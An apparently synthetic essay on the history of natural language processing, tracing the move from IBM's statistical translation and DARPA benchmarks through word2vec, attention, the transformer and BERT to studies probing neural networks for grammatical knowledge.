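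None of the group spoke French when they started. Several took a two-week course in New York, where the first novel they read was *Candide*, and they named the system after it. Brown explained the lack of linguistics at the beginning by saying, "We just didn't know any." Mercer then typed in the forms of 12,000 French verbs, and Brown took up Chomsky's transformational grammar. They programmed the system to break words into stems and endings and to undo the word order of questions, which shrank the vocabulary and made the probabilities more reliable.

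### What the linguists made of it

Brown said that COLING accepted the paper, and it is in the proceedings, though Jelinek remembered the review as a rejection. Brown also suggested that the review should have said "the force of crude computers is not science", because the machines of 1950 could hold between 20 and 2,000 ten-digit numbers. That seems a fair answer to the reviewer's history, but the remark about science is harder to answer, because a table of word pairs does not explain much about French.

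When DARPA began funding the IBM group, it brought the statisticians to meetings with people who built rule-based translation systems. Brown recalled that neither side had any idea what the other was talking about. Philip Resnik, a University of Pennsylvania student, was "the linguist" when he spent the summer of 1991 with the IBM group, but at Pennsylvania he and others who used statistics were "the antichrist" to the rest of the linguists.

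The best-known line from this period is Jelinek's remark about linguists, though nobody is sure of its exact wording. Church (2011), in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, reprints it from a textbook as "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up." Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, give the version most people know, which begins "Every time I fire a linguist". The difference matters a little, because Jelinek's own history of the group contains no firings. The three linguists were on loan and returned to their old department around 1978. In 2004 Jelinek called a talk "Some of My Best Friends Are Linguists", partly to correct the impression that he disliked them. The joke has lasted because it concisely makes the serious claim that building expert knowledge of language into a system can make it worse. Hermann Ney, who worked on speech and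 translation in Aachen, makes the claim soberly in *Statistical Methods* (Ney, 2009). One of his lessons from thirty years of speech recognition is that phonetics and linguistics had contributed little.

### Treebanks and test sets

IBM's head of computer science regarded translation as a luxury, so the group needed outside money. Charles Wayne at DARPA gave the group a three-year contract, although none of its members could understand the sentences they were translating. In return, he insisted that they write up their methods for others. Brown says they would not have stopped to write the 1993 paper without him.

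DARPA also paid for tests. In the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), a program had to read reports and fill in a form with details of each event, such as who had carried out an attack and what the target was. Only teams that took the test could attend. Another series, with evaluations every year from 1990 to 1994, tested programs that answered people's questions about flights and fares. Every team worked on the same material and was scored on the same scale, so a sponsor could see who was ahead without understanding how any of the programs worked. Manning traces this approach to the Cranfield tests of 1957 to 1967, in which Cyril Cleverdon compared ways of searching a document collection using a fixed set of queries and known right answers.

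Statistical programs also needed examples to learn from. Jelinek's group wanted a large treebank, a collection of sentences annotated by hand with their grammatical trees. A program can count rules in a treebank much as it counts words in plain text. If annotators have marked 1,000 verb phrases and 300 of them consist of a verb and a noun phrase, the rule that builds such phrases gets a probability of 0.3. Researchers thus returned to Chomsky's rewriting rules, now with probabilities estimated from data.

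In 1987 IBM commissioned a treebank from the University of Lancaster in England. Jelinek wanted quantity more than quality. He also thought intelligent native speakers would annotate better than linguists, since their mistakes would cancel out. The annotators were local housewives, led by someone who had dropped out of high school. Random mistakes do cancel, but if everyone misreads a construction in the same way, the program learns the misreading. That year Jelinek also lobbied DARPA for a large shared collection of American text, which led to the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania. The university released the Penn Treebank in 1993.

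With a treebank, researchers could measure how accurately a parser, a program that finds the grammatical structure of a sentence, did its job. They trained the parser on one part of the treebank and tested it on another, because it could get its training sentences perfectly right by memorising them. A committee organised by Ezra Black of IBM settled on a way to score the results. If the annotators marked 12 phrases in a sentence and the parser proposes 10, of which 8 match, its precision is 8/10 and its recall is 8/12. This method scores only the phrases the parser proposes, not its reasons for proposing them.

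Linguists still had work in annotation. They had to decide what counts as a phrase, whether "on fire" belongs to "the house" or to the verb before it, and what annotators should do with sentences that fit no category. A parser's score depends on these decisions, so one that scores 90% agrees with a particular description of English, which a linguist with a different theory might dispute. Linguists also built WordNet, a network of word senses, and collections that mark who did what to whom in a sentence. *Towards a Computational History of the ACL* (Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky, 2012) places much of this work in a group of research topics called "Linguistic Supervision". The name is reasonable, because linguists now supplied the correct answers and programs learned to match them.

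### How fast the field changed

In *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, Hall, Jurafsky and Manning (2008) ran a program that sorts words into topics according to which ones occur together on about 12,500 papers from the field's conferences and journal. The share of writing on probabilistic models rose from about 1988. Of the ten papers from that year that were most strongly about probability or classification, six were on speech or came from people who had already published on it. So the methods came from speech recognition, as Jelinek and Brown said. Only one of the ten papers had appeared at the ACL's own annual meeting, while five had appeared at COLING.

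Church and Liberman remember that very few papers at ACL conferences were statistical in 1990 and that nearly all were a decade later. Church had earlier plotted the rise in statistical papers from two independent surveys of ACL meetings, one by Bob Moore and one by Jelinek.

Anderson and colleagues tracked which topics each author worked on from 1980 to 2008 and found four distinct periods. The period from 1989 to 1994 covers most of the MUC and air travel evaluations. The evaluations brought in new researchers, and authors became more likely to keep publishing in the field. Many authors moved from older topics to probabilistic ones by working on the government's tasks. When the evaluations ended, researchers largely stopped publishing on those tasks but kept using the methods. This doesn't prove that DARPA caused the shift, because statistical methods were already taking over in speech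 research. The collection also includes the proceedings of DARPA's own workshops, so the government period looks busier than it may have seemed to the rest of the field.

Work on meaning and understanding fell steeply from 1978 until about 2001 and then levelled off, according to Hall and colleagues' data. Manning's summary of the 1990s includes the phrase "forget full semantic understanding". Researchers took up tasks they could score, such as labelling each word as a noun or a verb, or finding names in news stories. Resnik later said that "understanding" had been a dirty word for a long time.

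Kenneth Church, who worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories and published an influential program for labelling words in 1988, gives the participants' reasons for turning to statistics. Funding for artificial intelligence had collapsed around 1987, and sponsors wanted results they could rely on. Text was suddenly plentiful. The field had made little progress on problems that seemed to need full human intelligence, and his generation argued that it was better to do something simple than nothing. They knew Chomsky's objection that n-grams miss dependencies between distant words. But most of the dependencies a system met were between neighbouring words, and attempts to handle the distant ones tended to fix a few rare sentences and break more common ones.

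Some researchers wanted to combine rules with statistics rather than choose between them. In 1996 Resnik and Judith Klavans edited *The Balancing Act*, a book that grew out of a workshop on doing so. Relations between the two camps remained uneasy, and the proceedings of a 2009 workshop in Athens, *Interaction between Linguistics and Computational Linguistics*, have the subtitle "Virtuous, Vicious or Vacuous?" Language Log's *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote* reports that Resnik returned to the theme of *The Balancing Act* in 2026, speaking to the ACL in less hopeful terms.

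### Judging by the score

By 2000, researchers who wanted to show that an idea was good reported a higher score on unseen data than the previous one. People who lived through this change disagree about how it affected the field. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 NLP researchers for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), speaking with each for about an hour between November 2022 and May 2023. About two thirds worked at universities and the rest in industry. They were recruited partly through earlier participants' suggestions and chosen to cover a range of ages, places and specialities.

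The older participants described a small community in which everybody knew everybody. DARPA funded research without requiring results, and researchers demonstrated their programs to audiences, who judged them by whether any machine had done the same thing before. That stopped working as the field grew. The ACL's venues had 715 authors in 1980 and 17,829 in 2022, too many to vouch for one another personally. One participant said that "the climb started" after the Penn Treebank appeared. Another blamed Anthony Tether, who took over DARPA in 2001 and wanted to see metrics every year. But Tether can't be the only cause, since MUC had made its test compulsory more than a decade earlier.

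Some interviewees mourned the old willingness to fund strange ideas that might fail. Others thought benchmarks had brought people together and made the field give up techniques that had survived because they were elegant, despite performing badly. Nearly all now found benchmarks increasingly insufficient, though many still thought them necessary. One described the typical paper as an attempt to gain another 2% and get its number printed in bold. Several talked about "solving" a benchmark, but when asked, most of them backed away from claiming that this meant solving the problem it stood for. These are memories, some of them thirty years old, from people who mostly stayed in the field. ChatGPT also came out in the month the interviews began, which may have affected how they described the past. I would trust their accounts more for what the change felt like than for its dates.

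John Pierce had already objected to evaluation by scores three years after the ALPAC report, in a two-page letter on speech recognition that Church thinks the field has never properly answered. Pierce complained that even with statistics it was hard to tell whether a recogniser was any good, because one that scored 95% under one set of conditions did much worse under another. He also called pattern matching an artful deception, likely to succeed better and sooner than science. By Church's account, Pierce wanted applied work judged on its business case and science judged by other scientists, and a benchmark score provides neither kind of judgement.

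Church gives an example of what the simple methods left out. AT&T had a file of comments typed in by its operators, which annotators had marked as good, bad or neutral for the company. Loaded terms like "Mickey Mouse" were almost never neutral. They were bad for AT&T when they described AT&T and good when they described a competitor. The standard classifier gives each word a weight and adds the weights up, so it can't give one word opposite effects depending on what the word describes. Someone could add a feature for the combination, but the program would then have to work out which noun the insult describes, which requires syntax. In practice, most systems ignored such words and counted nouns.

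Church's larger complaint was about teaching. He and his colleagues had wanted "a seat at the table" but came to dominate the field. Students were finishing doctorates with a deep knowledge of machine learning or statistical translation without having heard of basic findings in linguistics, and the textbooks left out Pierce. That was tolerable while there were easy gains to make, but Church expected those to run out, and thought the next generation would then need what it had not been taught. Resnik described a milder version of the problem at the 2013 event where Brown and Mercer spoke. He said it was depressing to spend a year on an interesting idea and then find that doubling the language model's training text raised the translation score by more.

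Church described the field as a pendulum that swung from empiricism in the 1950s to rationalism in the 1970s, back to empiricism in the 1990s and, with a question mark, to rationalism again in the 2010s. The last swing didn't happen, and in 2021 he and Liberman kept the first three eras but made the fourth another kind of empiricism, neural networks. They also replaced the pendulum with the image of herds migrating over a changing landscape, where a group that looks marginal in one period may be the next to flourish. Some of the people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed blamed benchmarks for the neglect of neural networks until about 2011, since nobody would fund a method that scored badly at first. Church and Liberman think shared benchmarks have been good for neural networks, and they pass on a suggestion from colleagues that the field was slow to accept neural networks because it had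 no way to check whether they were a good idea. Both accounts can be true, because a widely accepted benchmark can discourage work on a method while its scores are low and then quickly persuade people to adopt it once it outscores the alternatives.

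## How neural networks displaced the field's own methods, 2013 to 2019

Between 2013 and 2019, neural networks overtook statistical systems on one benchmark after another, and each time researchers stopped building some component they had previously designed by hand. In *A (computational) linguistic farce in three acts* (2017), Pereira, by then a vice president at Google, attributed this to a long-standing weakness of count-based models, which treated similar words as unrelated. He and others had tried many remedies, including word classes like those he used on Chomsky's "colorless green ideas" sentence, and found them all "ineffective or computationally infeasible". Neural networks took over language modelling and then translation, in what Pereira called "a rout".

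### Word vectors

Around 2010, researchers had to choose which features of a text a statistical system would use. To find names in news stories, for example, they listed features such as whether a word had a capital letter, whether it followed "Mr", or whether another program had labelled it a noun. The learning program only set a weight for each feature. Choosing good features took time and some knowledge of language.

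*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced a fast way to learn embeddings from raw text, now known as word2vec. One version adjusts each word's embedding to better predict the words up to ten places away. Another predicts a word from the average of the embeddings of the four words before it and the four after. Both leave out the layer that made earlier neural language models slow. Training on 1.6 billion words took less than a day, whereas an earlier recurrent network had taken about eight weeks on one processor to train on 320 million.

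The embeddings also supported a kind of arithmetic. If one subtracts the embedding of "man" from that of "king" and adds that of "woman", the closest embedding, leaving out those three words, is that of "queen". Mikolov and colleagues left out the question's own words in this way, which makes the result look better, because the closest embedding is otherwise often that of "king" itself. The arithmetic works because the neighbours of "king" differ from those of "queen" in much the same way as the neighbours of "man" differ from those of "woman". On about 19,500 such questions, the first version got 55% of those about meaning right (Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?) and 59% of those about grammar (great is to greater as tough is to what?), compared with 9% and 36% for the recurrent network.

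Researchers could now feed ready-made embeddings into almost any system in place of many hand-written features. But Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, pointed out that such embeddings ignore word order, and that the meaning of "Air Canada" can't be worked out from the meanings of "Air" and "Canada". Each word also has only one embedding, an average over all its uses. Around 2000, the embedding of "cell" moved away from "closet" and "dungeon" and towards "phone" and "cordless", although people still used the word for prison cells.

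### Translation without an alignment model

The translation systems that grew out of IBM's work had many parts, each tuned separately. One part aligned the words of matched sentences, and another stored a table of phrase pairs with their probabilities. Researchers first added neural networks to these systems as an extra component. In *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014), a network scored the phrase pairs in such a table, and the translations improved.

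Later that year, *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) presented a system that translated using only neural networks. One recurrent network reads an English sentence one word at a time and updates a list of numbers after each word. A second network then produces the French from the final list. The system scored 34.8 on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, compared with 33.3 for a phrase-based system.

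The list has the same length for a sentence of five words as for one of fifty. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this was why such networks did badly on long sentences. Their network keeps a separate list $h_j$ for every source word and mixes the lists afresh for each word it produces:

$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}$$

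Here $e_{ij}$ is a score, computed by a small network, for how much source word *j* matters to output word *i*. The second formula, called softmax, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. This method is called attention. For example, "the man" in French is "l'homme", and the article could be "le", "la", "les" or "l'", depending on the noun. If the scores for the French article are 2 for "the" and 1 for "man", the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The mixture then contains some information about the noun, so the network can produce "l'".

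Unlike the alignments in IBM Model 1, attention weights are a step in computing the next word, so ordinary training corrects them along with the rest of the network, and a separate alignment model became unnecessary. Bahdanau and colleagues also skipped the IBM group's step of reducing words to stems.

| BLEU score, English to French | All sentences | Sentences with known words only |
|---|---|---|
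| Recurrent network without attention | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| The same with attention | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| With attention, trained for longer | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Moses (phrase-based) | 33.30 | 35.63 |

Moses still scored higher on the full test, largely because the neural systems' vocabularies covered only the 30,000 most frequent words of each language. On sentences without unknown words, the best network scored slightly higher than Moses, even though Moses had been trained on an additional 418 million words.

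### The transformer and BERT

A recurrent network has to read words in order, so spreading a sentence over many processors doesn't speed it up much. Information about a word twenty places back also has to survive twenty updates. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues removed the recurrence and kept the attention. In their transformer, each word's new list of numbers is a weighted mixture over all the words in the sentence, computed in one step however far apart they are. A transformer can therefore connect an "if" to a distant "then" as directly as it connects two neighbouring words, which no n-gram model could do over a long enough gap.

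The network multiplies each word's embedding by three tables of learned parameters, which gives three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. With these lists stacked into the tables *Q*, *K* and *V*,

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The model scores each pair of words by taking the dot product of one word's query and the other's key, then dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$. It converts the scores into weights and uses them to mix the values. Queries and keys are lists of $d_k$ = 64 numbers, and for random lists of that length with typical values around 1, the dot product is usually about √64 = 8. Without the division, scores that large would put almost all the weight on one word, and training could then make only tiny adjustments. Each layer runs eight sets of these calculations in parallel. Since none of this depends on word order,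 the model adds numbers from sine and cosine waves to each embedding to mark its position.

The transformer scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, against 26.4 for the best earlier system, with less than a third of the training computation. Vaswani and colleagues also trained it on 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank to produce a sentence's grammatical tree as if translating the sentence. It scored 91.3, against 90.4 for a statistical parser from Berkeley and 91.7 for the best system trained on the same sentences. It reached 92.7 when they also trained it on the output of older parsers for 17 million more sentences.

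In October 2018, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) turned the transformer into a component that anyone could reuse with *BERT*. They trained it on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia to predict 15% of the tokens from the words on both sides. They replaced most of these tokens with a blank marker, but because the marker would never appear in a real task, they replaced a tenth with random words and left another tenth unchanged. The network computes the numbers that represent each word from the whole sentence, so "cell" gets different numbers in a sentence about a prison than in one about a phone shop.

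Before BERT, researchers usually designed a separate network for each task, such as question answering or paraphrase. With BERT, they could start from the same trained network, add one output layer and continue training on their own examples, often for less than an hour. For a yes-or-no task, the large version needs only 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 new parameters on top of its 340 million. BERT also didn't need a parser to analyse the sentence first. On GLUE, a collection of language understanding tasks, BERT averaged 82.1, compared with 75.1 for OpenAI's first GPT model and 74.0 for the best results before GPT. Its largest gain over those earlier results was on a test of judging whether sentences are acceptable English, where the score rose from 35.0 to 60.5 on a scale where 0 is chance. Researchers soon began studying how much grammar BERT had learned.

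### How the field took it

In *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning*, Manning (2015), then president of the ACL, advised his field not to panic about deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers. Deep learning was already spreading rapidly through the field's conferences, and a speaker at a machine learning workshop had just compared NLP to a rabbit in the headlights, waiting to be flattened. Manning argued that it could only help that the most influential people in machine learning were calling language the problem to work on. He also argued that his field was "the domain science of language technology", and that its problems would remain whatever the best learning method was. He observed that deep learning had halved the errors in Google's voicemail transcription but had brought only modest gains in harder language tasks, mostly through word vectors. He thought those gains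 might easily stay modest, but they later grew.

The essay is better on what researchers might do with the new tools. Manning noted that "kind of", a phrase in the rabbit remark, began as a noun phrase, as in "that kind of knife", and over centuries also became a hedge. His classmate Whitney Tabor had modelled that change with a small recurrent network in 1994. Manning wanted researchers to do more work like this and chase scores less. Two years later Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, complained that papers reported "better and better numbers, but less and less insight".

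In June 2017 Yoav Goldberg of Bar-Ilan University, who used neural networks in his own research, published a 3,500-word attack on *Adversarial Generation of Natural Language* (2017), a paper from the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms. The paper trained one network to generate text and a second to tell that text from the real thing, a method that had worked well for images. Goldberg told deep learning researchers to "leave language alone and stop saying you solve it". Synced's *Deep Learning Paper Sparks Online Feud!* (2017) reports his main objections. Goldberg objected that the title referred to natural language, but the system produced short sequences from small vocabularies. The group had tested it partly on strings generated by simple artificial grammars, including "what everything they take everything away from", which he said was not even grammatical. He also expected other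 researchers to cite the paper because of the laboratory's reputation.

Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, answered that communities need time to adopt the best of each other's methods. He also defended posting papers before peer review. Xavier Amatriain of Quora thought Goldberg was mainly demanding respect for having a hard problem. That was unfair, since most of the objections concerned evidence. In *Response to Goldberg's Blog on Deep Learning for NLG* (2017), Ehud Reiter, a specialist in generating text, described a paper he had heard at a leading conference in 2016. Its training data included the output of a rule-based system, so the network was learning to imitate hand-written rules. The presenter didn't know the earlier work, and Reiter thought the results looked worse than texts his own community had produced fifteen years before. He also asked how anyone could measure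 such a system's worst output as well as its average, which matters much more now that people use these systems for medical advice.

Goldberg was right about the method, which nobody uses to build today's chatbots. But the paper he attacked was a poor guide to what neural networks could do with language, and the transformer paper appeared within days of the dispute. Pereira criticized both sides. He argued that neural networks were learning toy languages, much as the rule-builders had once worked on them, but that the statisticians' benchmarks were also unlike real life. The Penn Treebank is largely business news, and a parser trained on it does badly on text from the web.

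Most researchers who have described their first reaction to the transformer remember being unimpressed. In 2025 Quanta Magazine published an oral history based on interviews with 19 current and former NLP researchers. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University recalled a Google workshop where Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the transformer's designers, almost taunted the audience with how little the model owed to insight about language. She said the main reaction was "This is all just hacks." Tom McCoy, now a linguist at Yale, was on a research team that considered transformers that summer and dismissed them as "a flash in the pan". Christopher Potts, who chairs linguistics at Stanford, said that the paper passed him by. Ray Mooney of the University of Texas still thinks the transformer is conceptually the wrong model for language, but says he failed to see what a wrong model could do with enough data. His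 student Nazneen Rajani, who was in the same reading group, thought the transformer was a turning point.

These memories were recorded eight years later, but they fit what people were saying at the time. In February 2018 LeCun and Manning debated how much structure researchers should build into neural networks. The moderator, who wrote Stanford AI Lab's *Deep Learning, Structure and Innate Priors* (2018), had named "the return of linguistic structure" as one of the top trends of 2017. BERT came out eight months after the debate. The sceptics also had evidence. The Gradient's *NLP's generalization problem, and how researchers are tackling it* describes a test in which a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A simple program got more than half the answers right without seeing the first sentence, so a high score on the test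 proved less than it appeared to.

After BERT, researchers mostly stopped resisting neural methods and began to imitate it. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student, remembers people dropping many projects immediately. Anna Rogers, then a young postdoc, recalled asking herself who she was to say that the field was wrong. Gururaja and colleagues found that 46.7% of the 2021 papers in the ACL's archive cited BERT. Only two other papers had ever been cited by more than 20% of a single year's papers.

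### Who could claim the new methods

Google researchers produced word2vec, the transformer and BERT, and attention came largely from a machine learning group in Montreal. None of the four designs started from a theory of grammar. Someone who wrote grammar rules for a translation system in 1980 could identify what her knowledge had contributed to it. Someone who annotated a treebank could also do this, though less directly. After 2018 few linguists could identify such a contribution, and engineers could reasonably say that they had built their systems without linguists.

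As Manning describes the method, a researcher chooses the network's design and a measure of error, and training determines the rest. The people who built BERT therefore knew how they had trained it, but this didn't tell them how it handled relative clauses, for example. That had to be found by experiment, and a linguist was at least as likely as they were to know which sentences to test.

The central idea also had roots in linguistics. Zellig Harris argued in 1954 that words which differ in meaning also differ in the contexts they appear in, and the British linguist J. R. Firth wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Researchers in distributional semantics, which studies meaning through such contexts, had been using computers to build tables of word contexts for decades before word2vec. Mikolov and colleagues mention that representing words as vectors "has a long history",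 but the work they cite for it is on neural networks. Devlin and colleagues trace learned representations of words back to a 1992 paper by Brown's group at IBM, which sorted words into classes by their neighbours.

The claim is partly fair. Harris and Firth anticipated why word2vec works, but neither gave anyone reason to expect that a system trained to fill in blanks in billions of words could answer questions about a paragraph. The statisticians who acted on the idea before 2013 mostly couldn't get useful results from it, as Pereira admits of his own work. Manning would also credit the psychologists David Rumelhart and Jay McClelland, who studied neural networks in the 1980s as models of the mind and whom hardly anyone was citing by 2015.

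### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, saw the same history as a case of a general rule. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that researchers keep building their own knowledge into their systems, which is satisfying and helps at first. Then progress stalls, and a more general method that can use more computing power overtakes them. His examples are Go, computer vision, speech recognition from the DARPA projects of the 1970s onwards, and chess, where massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Because computing gets steadily cheaper, he thinks search and learning are the methods that last, and he calls the time spent on building in knowledge "a colossal waste".

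Jelinek's trigrams and BERT fit Sutton's account well. The transformer fits less neatly. It beat its rivals in 2017 with less computation because it had a better design, which came from work on a specific problem in translating long sentences. Sutton could answer that the design won by removing assumptions about word order, and that it later let researchers use far more computing power, as Quanta Magazine's interviewees saw with GPT-3 in 2020. Even so, people had to find the design. Sutton's lesson is also about which systems perform best, so it does not bear on whether grammars explain anything about human language, which is what many linguists wanted from them.

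Opitz and colleagues object that linguistic knowledge moved to other parts of the work. People still have to choose the data, define the task and judge the output. Crowd workers, for example, misranked translation systems that professional translators ranked correctly. Researchers who wrote test sentences with negation in mind found that most automatic scores barely penalised a translation that reversed a negation. The tests behind the milestones of these years also drew on linguistic knowledge. Nine of the fourteen question types in the word2vec test are grammatical categories such as plurals and superlatives, and the acceptability test on which BERT gained so much consists of example sentences from linguists' publications.

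All this concerns how systems are measured, whereas Sutton was writing about how they are built. Opitz and colleagues come close to granting his point when they write that, without linguistics, many systems might look similar though the field would not. They also count translation, rhetoric and language teaching as linguistics, which makes their case easier to make. On that definition, a hospital interpreter who notices that a program has left out a "not" is supplying linguistic expertise, even if she has never studied linguistic theory.

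## What tests of grammar in neural networks have shown

After BERT, linguists could still claim to know how to test for knowledge of a language. A network trained on raw text contains no written rules, so to find out which rule it follows, researchers have to test it on sentences where the candidate rules give different answers. Generative linguists had been inventing such sentences since the 1950s to study people, and computational linguists began using them on neural networks around 2016.

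### Agreement at a distance

A program that makes each verb agree with the nearest noun would get the verb wrong in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", because the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular while the subject, "keys", is plural. Researchers call a noun like "cabinet" an agreement attractor, and people sometimes make the same mistake.

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, tested an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network then common in language processing. They trained the network on 9% of about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences and kept 90% for testing, so that the test set would include enough rare constructions to measure. The network read each sentence up to the verb and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural.

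The full network predicted the wrong verb number only 0.83% of the time. But a second network that saw only the common nouns was wrong only 4.2% of the time, because most sentences are short and easy. The gap was much larger in sentences with attractors, which are nouns between the subject and the verb that differ from the subject in number. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full network's error rate rose to about 6% and the noun-only network's to 46%. With four attractors, the full network was wrong 17.6% of the time, still far better than guessing. It did worst on sentences like "The landmarks this article lists here are also run-of-the-mill", where English allows the writer to leave out "that". Its error rate there was 25%, against 9.9% when the word was present, so it was relying heavily on small words that mark structure.

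Linzen and colleagues also examined the network's internal activity on "The toys of the boy", where the verb must agree with "toys", and "The toys that the boy", where the next verb must agree with "boy". In the first phrase, one of the network's 50 internal units tracked whether "toys" was singular or plural. In the second, it reset at "that" and did the same for "boy". In a longer phrase about a man from the office across the street, the same unit gradually stopped tracking the subject's number, and the network got the verb wrong.

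The researchers had so far trained the network directly on agreement. They then trained one purely as a language model and tested it by comparing the probabilities it gave "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Its error rate was 6.78% overall, and it did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. A Google language model with 1.04 billion parameters was wrong on 28.5% of sentences with just one attractor. The researchers concluded that predicting words doesn't teach a network this kind of dependency, and that it needs some explicit instruction in grammar.

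That conclusion lasted about two years. In 2018, other groups reported that language models usually gave the correct verb a higher probability, and in 2019 Goldberg himself found that BERT did well on agreement, although it had been trained to fill in missing words. Researchers kept using the test and built similar ones for many other constructions.

### Right for the wrong reasons

A network can also score well without following the rule the test is meant to measure, like the program that judged whether one sentence implied another without reading the first. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that networks took a subtler shortcut in the same kind of test, answering "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. In MNLI, a standard training collection, they counted 2,158 examples that fitted this shortcut and only 261 that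 contradicted it. About half of the 261 had a negation in the first sentence only, so a network could get those right with another shortcut.

They therefore wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 examples from each. The shortcut gives the right answer in half of the templates and the wrong one in the other half. They also tested two narrower versions of the shortcut, for cases where the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first or a complete clause within it. BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. Its scores on the new examples, where guessing would score 50%, were as follows:

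| Overlap between the sentences | Example where the shortcut fails | BERT when the shortcut works | BERT when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Unbroken stretch | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| Complete clause | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

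When the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, BERT was never right. Online workers who took the same test scored 76%, and linguists scored 97%. The workers made about as many mistakes where the shortcut works as where it fails, so they probably weren't using it.

BERT's results on agreement suggest that it could tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore blamed the training examples, which rarely required it to use that information for this task. When they added 30,000 examples like their own, about 8% of the original training set, BERT scored 100%. To check whether it had memorised the templates, they repeated the experiment with some kinds of sentence left out of the added examples. BERT handled some of the missing kinds well, but it scored 0% on passives where the answer should be "yes", such as whether "The authors were supported by the tourists"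 implies that the tourists supported the authors. All the passives left in the added examples had the answer "no", and BERT had apparently learned a new shortcut of answering "no" to passives.

### Syntax trees in BERT's internal values

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole grammatical trees inside BERT. Hewitt's explanation, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". It contains the words "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one who has run out. In the tree, "chef" is one link from "was", while "store", the word next to "was", is four links away, through "to", "went" and "chef".

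If BERT represents this tree, the distances between its lists of numbers for the words might reflect the number of links. Those lists also have to carry meaning, spelling and much else, so Hewitt and Manning searched for a table of numbers *B* that picks out the part of each list relevant to syntax:

$$d(w_i, w_j) \approx \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

Here *d* is the number of links between two words, and *h* is BERT's list of numbers for a word. Training adjusts *B* to make the two sides as close as possible on sentences annotated by hand. To test *B* on a new sentence, the researchers join each word to its nearest neighbours and compare the resulting tree with the annotators' tree.

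The distance is squared because ordinary distances can't reproduce most trees. For example, "chef" is one link away from each of "The", "went" and "was", and those three are two links away from one another. If two points are both one unit from "chef" and two units from each other, they must lie on exactly opposite sides of it, and no third point can be opposite both. Squared distances can reproduce any tree, given enough dimensions, if each link is a step of length one at right angles to all the others. By Pythagoras, the squared distance across two links is then 1 + 1 = 2, and "store", four links from "was", is at a squared distance of 4.

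The survey *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the probe recovered 82.5% of the links from the large version of BERT, and 77.0% from ELMo, a recurrent model that also gives a word different numbers in different contexts. The probe failed on embeddings that ignore context. The thesis *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that later researchers found a single table *B* worked for all the languages they tried in a multilingual version of BERT. It also reports that the probe's trees usually matched one scheme for drawing dependency trees better than another, so the probe's score, like a parser's, depends partly on which scheme the reference trees follow.

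The probe had learned from annotated sentences, however, so perhaps the probe was the thing that had learned grammar. With enough examples, a powerful probe can learn almost any task from a network's internal values, as long as they identify the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. For a probe that labels parts of speech, they give every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45. "Cat" might always count as a past-tense verb, wherever it appears. BERT and ELMo can't have learned these labels from English text, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. The difference between its score on the real task and its score on the random one is its selectivity. On the first layer of ELMo they found:

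| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (a weighted sum) | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The first two probes are equally accurate, but the second would have scored nearly as well on random labels. On a task about links between words, one probe scored higher on the random version than on the real one. Comparing real and random versions can also change a conclusion about the network. Probes on ELMo's first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second, but the second layer's probes were more selective, meaning that their accuracy fell further when the labels were random. It is therefore unclear which layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Manning's probe is linear, which counts in its favour.

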